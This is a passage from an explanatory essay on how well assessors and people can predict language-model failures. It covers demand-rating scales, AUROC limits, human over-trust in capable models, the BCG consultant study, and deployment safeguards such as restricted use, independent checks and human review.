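In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave their assessor a description of what each question requires. To produce it, they wrote 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. A question about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

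GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks for *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The version published in *Nature* reports that five people who rated a sample agreed well with one another, and that GPT-4o agreed well with their consensus.

A model's ability is measured on the same scales, as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. Comparing abilities with demands can explain why a small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on primary-school word problems but 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems.

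For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a random forest, which makes predictions by averaging the results of many decision trees. They compared each forest with two assessors that worked from the question's text. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Questions in the test | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama model | Simple word features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
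| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama model did, but their calibration error was much smaller (0.011 against 0.043). They ranked questions better than the Llama model only on new material. The assessor with simple word features did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks.

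Prediction scores for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while those for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where o1 fails, and that its 63 tasks left many combinations of demands untested.

Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate at predicting performance on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which measures ranking rather than accuracy and comes from familiar tasks.

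Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and must keep its errors to 10%. If the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the model could answer the following shares of questions at each of these AUROCs.

| AUROC | Share of questions the model could answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | None |
| 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 41% |
| 0.81 | 58% |
| 0.84 | 65% |

On a new benchmark, an assessor with the average AUROC of 0.75 would have to reject about three in five questions, and one in ten of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

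The variety of questions makes a high AUROC easier to achieve. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on the collection's date arithmetic and 27.2% on its chemistry, so an assessor can rank many pairs correctly just by telling easy subjects from hard ones. PredictaBoard trained its assessors and ran its main test on a single exam benchmark, which may be one reason they did so much worse.

Failure is harder to predict within a family of variants. Two versions of the Alice problem would presumably get the same ratings on all 18 scales, since they require the same reasoning and arithmetic. The assessor would then give both the same chance of success, though GPT-4's results on them could be nearly opposite. Demand ratings can predict which kinds of question a model is likely to get wrong, but they can't distinguish between near-identical inputs with the same ratings.

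### How well people predict

Most users have no assessor and judge a system by the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this with a survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

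For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn, with an AUROC of 0.81. For example, the model predicted that people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

People sometimes misjudged whether a model would answer a question correctly, even after seeing its answer to a very similar one. Llama-2-70B correctly tracked three footballers as they swapped positions, and people who saw this became more confident that it would solve another problem of the same kind. That problem differed mainly in the starting positions, and the model got it wrong.

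Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations matched the abilities of eight models. They assumed that a person uses a model only when they think the probability that it will be right is above some threshold. The higher the threshold, the more heavily the score penalizes trust in a wrong answer. At 50%, right and wrong answers count equally, while at 99% a wrong answer counts 99 times as much.

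| Model | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% | Threshold of 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But at 99%, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so another sample could easily change the order. This part of the study also uses the small language model's estimates of people's beliefs.

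The low scores are more informative than their order. At the 99% threshold, a score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that, by these estimates, people gave its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right on average. However, they had seen only one other answer from the model, and a regular user would have seen many more.

The argument behind the study doesn't depend on those small differences. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. The same user sees the second model solve an advanced calculus problem, assumes it can do basic calculus too, and gives it all three subjects in equal amounts, so a third of its answers are wrong. The second model is more capable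 but makes more errors in use.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when professionals rely on a model for work it can't do. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

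Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarizes a study in which consultants worked with or without GPT-4. On product-development tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants using it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. Other consultants got a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

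According to MIT Sloan, the researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would make an error. The loss of about 19 points therefore shows how much harm misplaced trust can do, but not how often consultants meet such a task. Most people in the comparison group could solve the case unaided, so at least some of those with GPT-4 must have done worse than they would have without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a task that a current model fails would probably look different.

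Morris and colleagues propose giving users a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and comparing it with the strengths and weaknesses users perceive. The consultants might have learned from such a profile that the model was weak on that kind of business case, but no user study has tested the proposal yet. A profile by task also couldn't show which individual variants within a task the model would get wrong.

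### What to do when prediction is poor

A deployer can restrict the system to conditions where tests have found few errors. This is the best-supported option, because a random sample can put an upper limit on the error rate in those conditions without predicting individual errors. However, the system then handles fewer inputs. For the refund assistant, staff would have to handle every request outside those conditions, and the shop would need a reliable way to sort requests as they arrive.

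Independent checks can allow the assistant to be used more widely. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and a second system catches 80 of those errors but also rejects 10% of the 900 right answers. Only 20 errors get through, but staff must review 170 requests. The benefit depends on the two systems making errors on different inputs. The image networks CORnet-S and ResNet-50, for example, made such similar errors that one would be a poor check on the other. An ordinary program that compares the purchase date with the time limit is a better check on the assistant because it doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, but such programs can only check answers that fixed rules can verify.

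Keeping a person in charge is the usual choice when the stakes are high. Arachne cites a 2026 study in which 68% of AI agents in real use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The evidence that this catches errors is mixed. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) that human supervision has long been a fail-safe for brittle systems, but that people often trust automation too much and find it increasingly hard to tell when a system will fail. Many of the consultants submitted a wrong answer even though they were in charge of their own work.

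The person also can't rely on the system to ask for help. Arachne describes a benchmark that removes information an agent needs and lets the agent ask a simulated user for it. When the benchmark first appeared, models completed about 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts if they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% if they had to notice that something was missing and ask for it.

A person can check the system's answer without being swayed by it if they work out their own first, but this takes as long as doing the work without the system. In an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people that Arachne cites, the most common worry about AI was unreliability, which included the complaint that having to check its answers defeats the purpose of using it.
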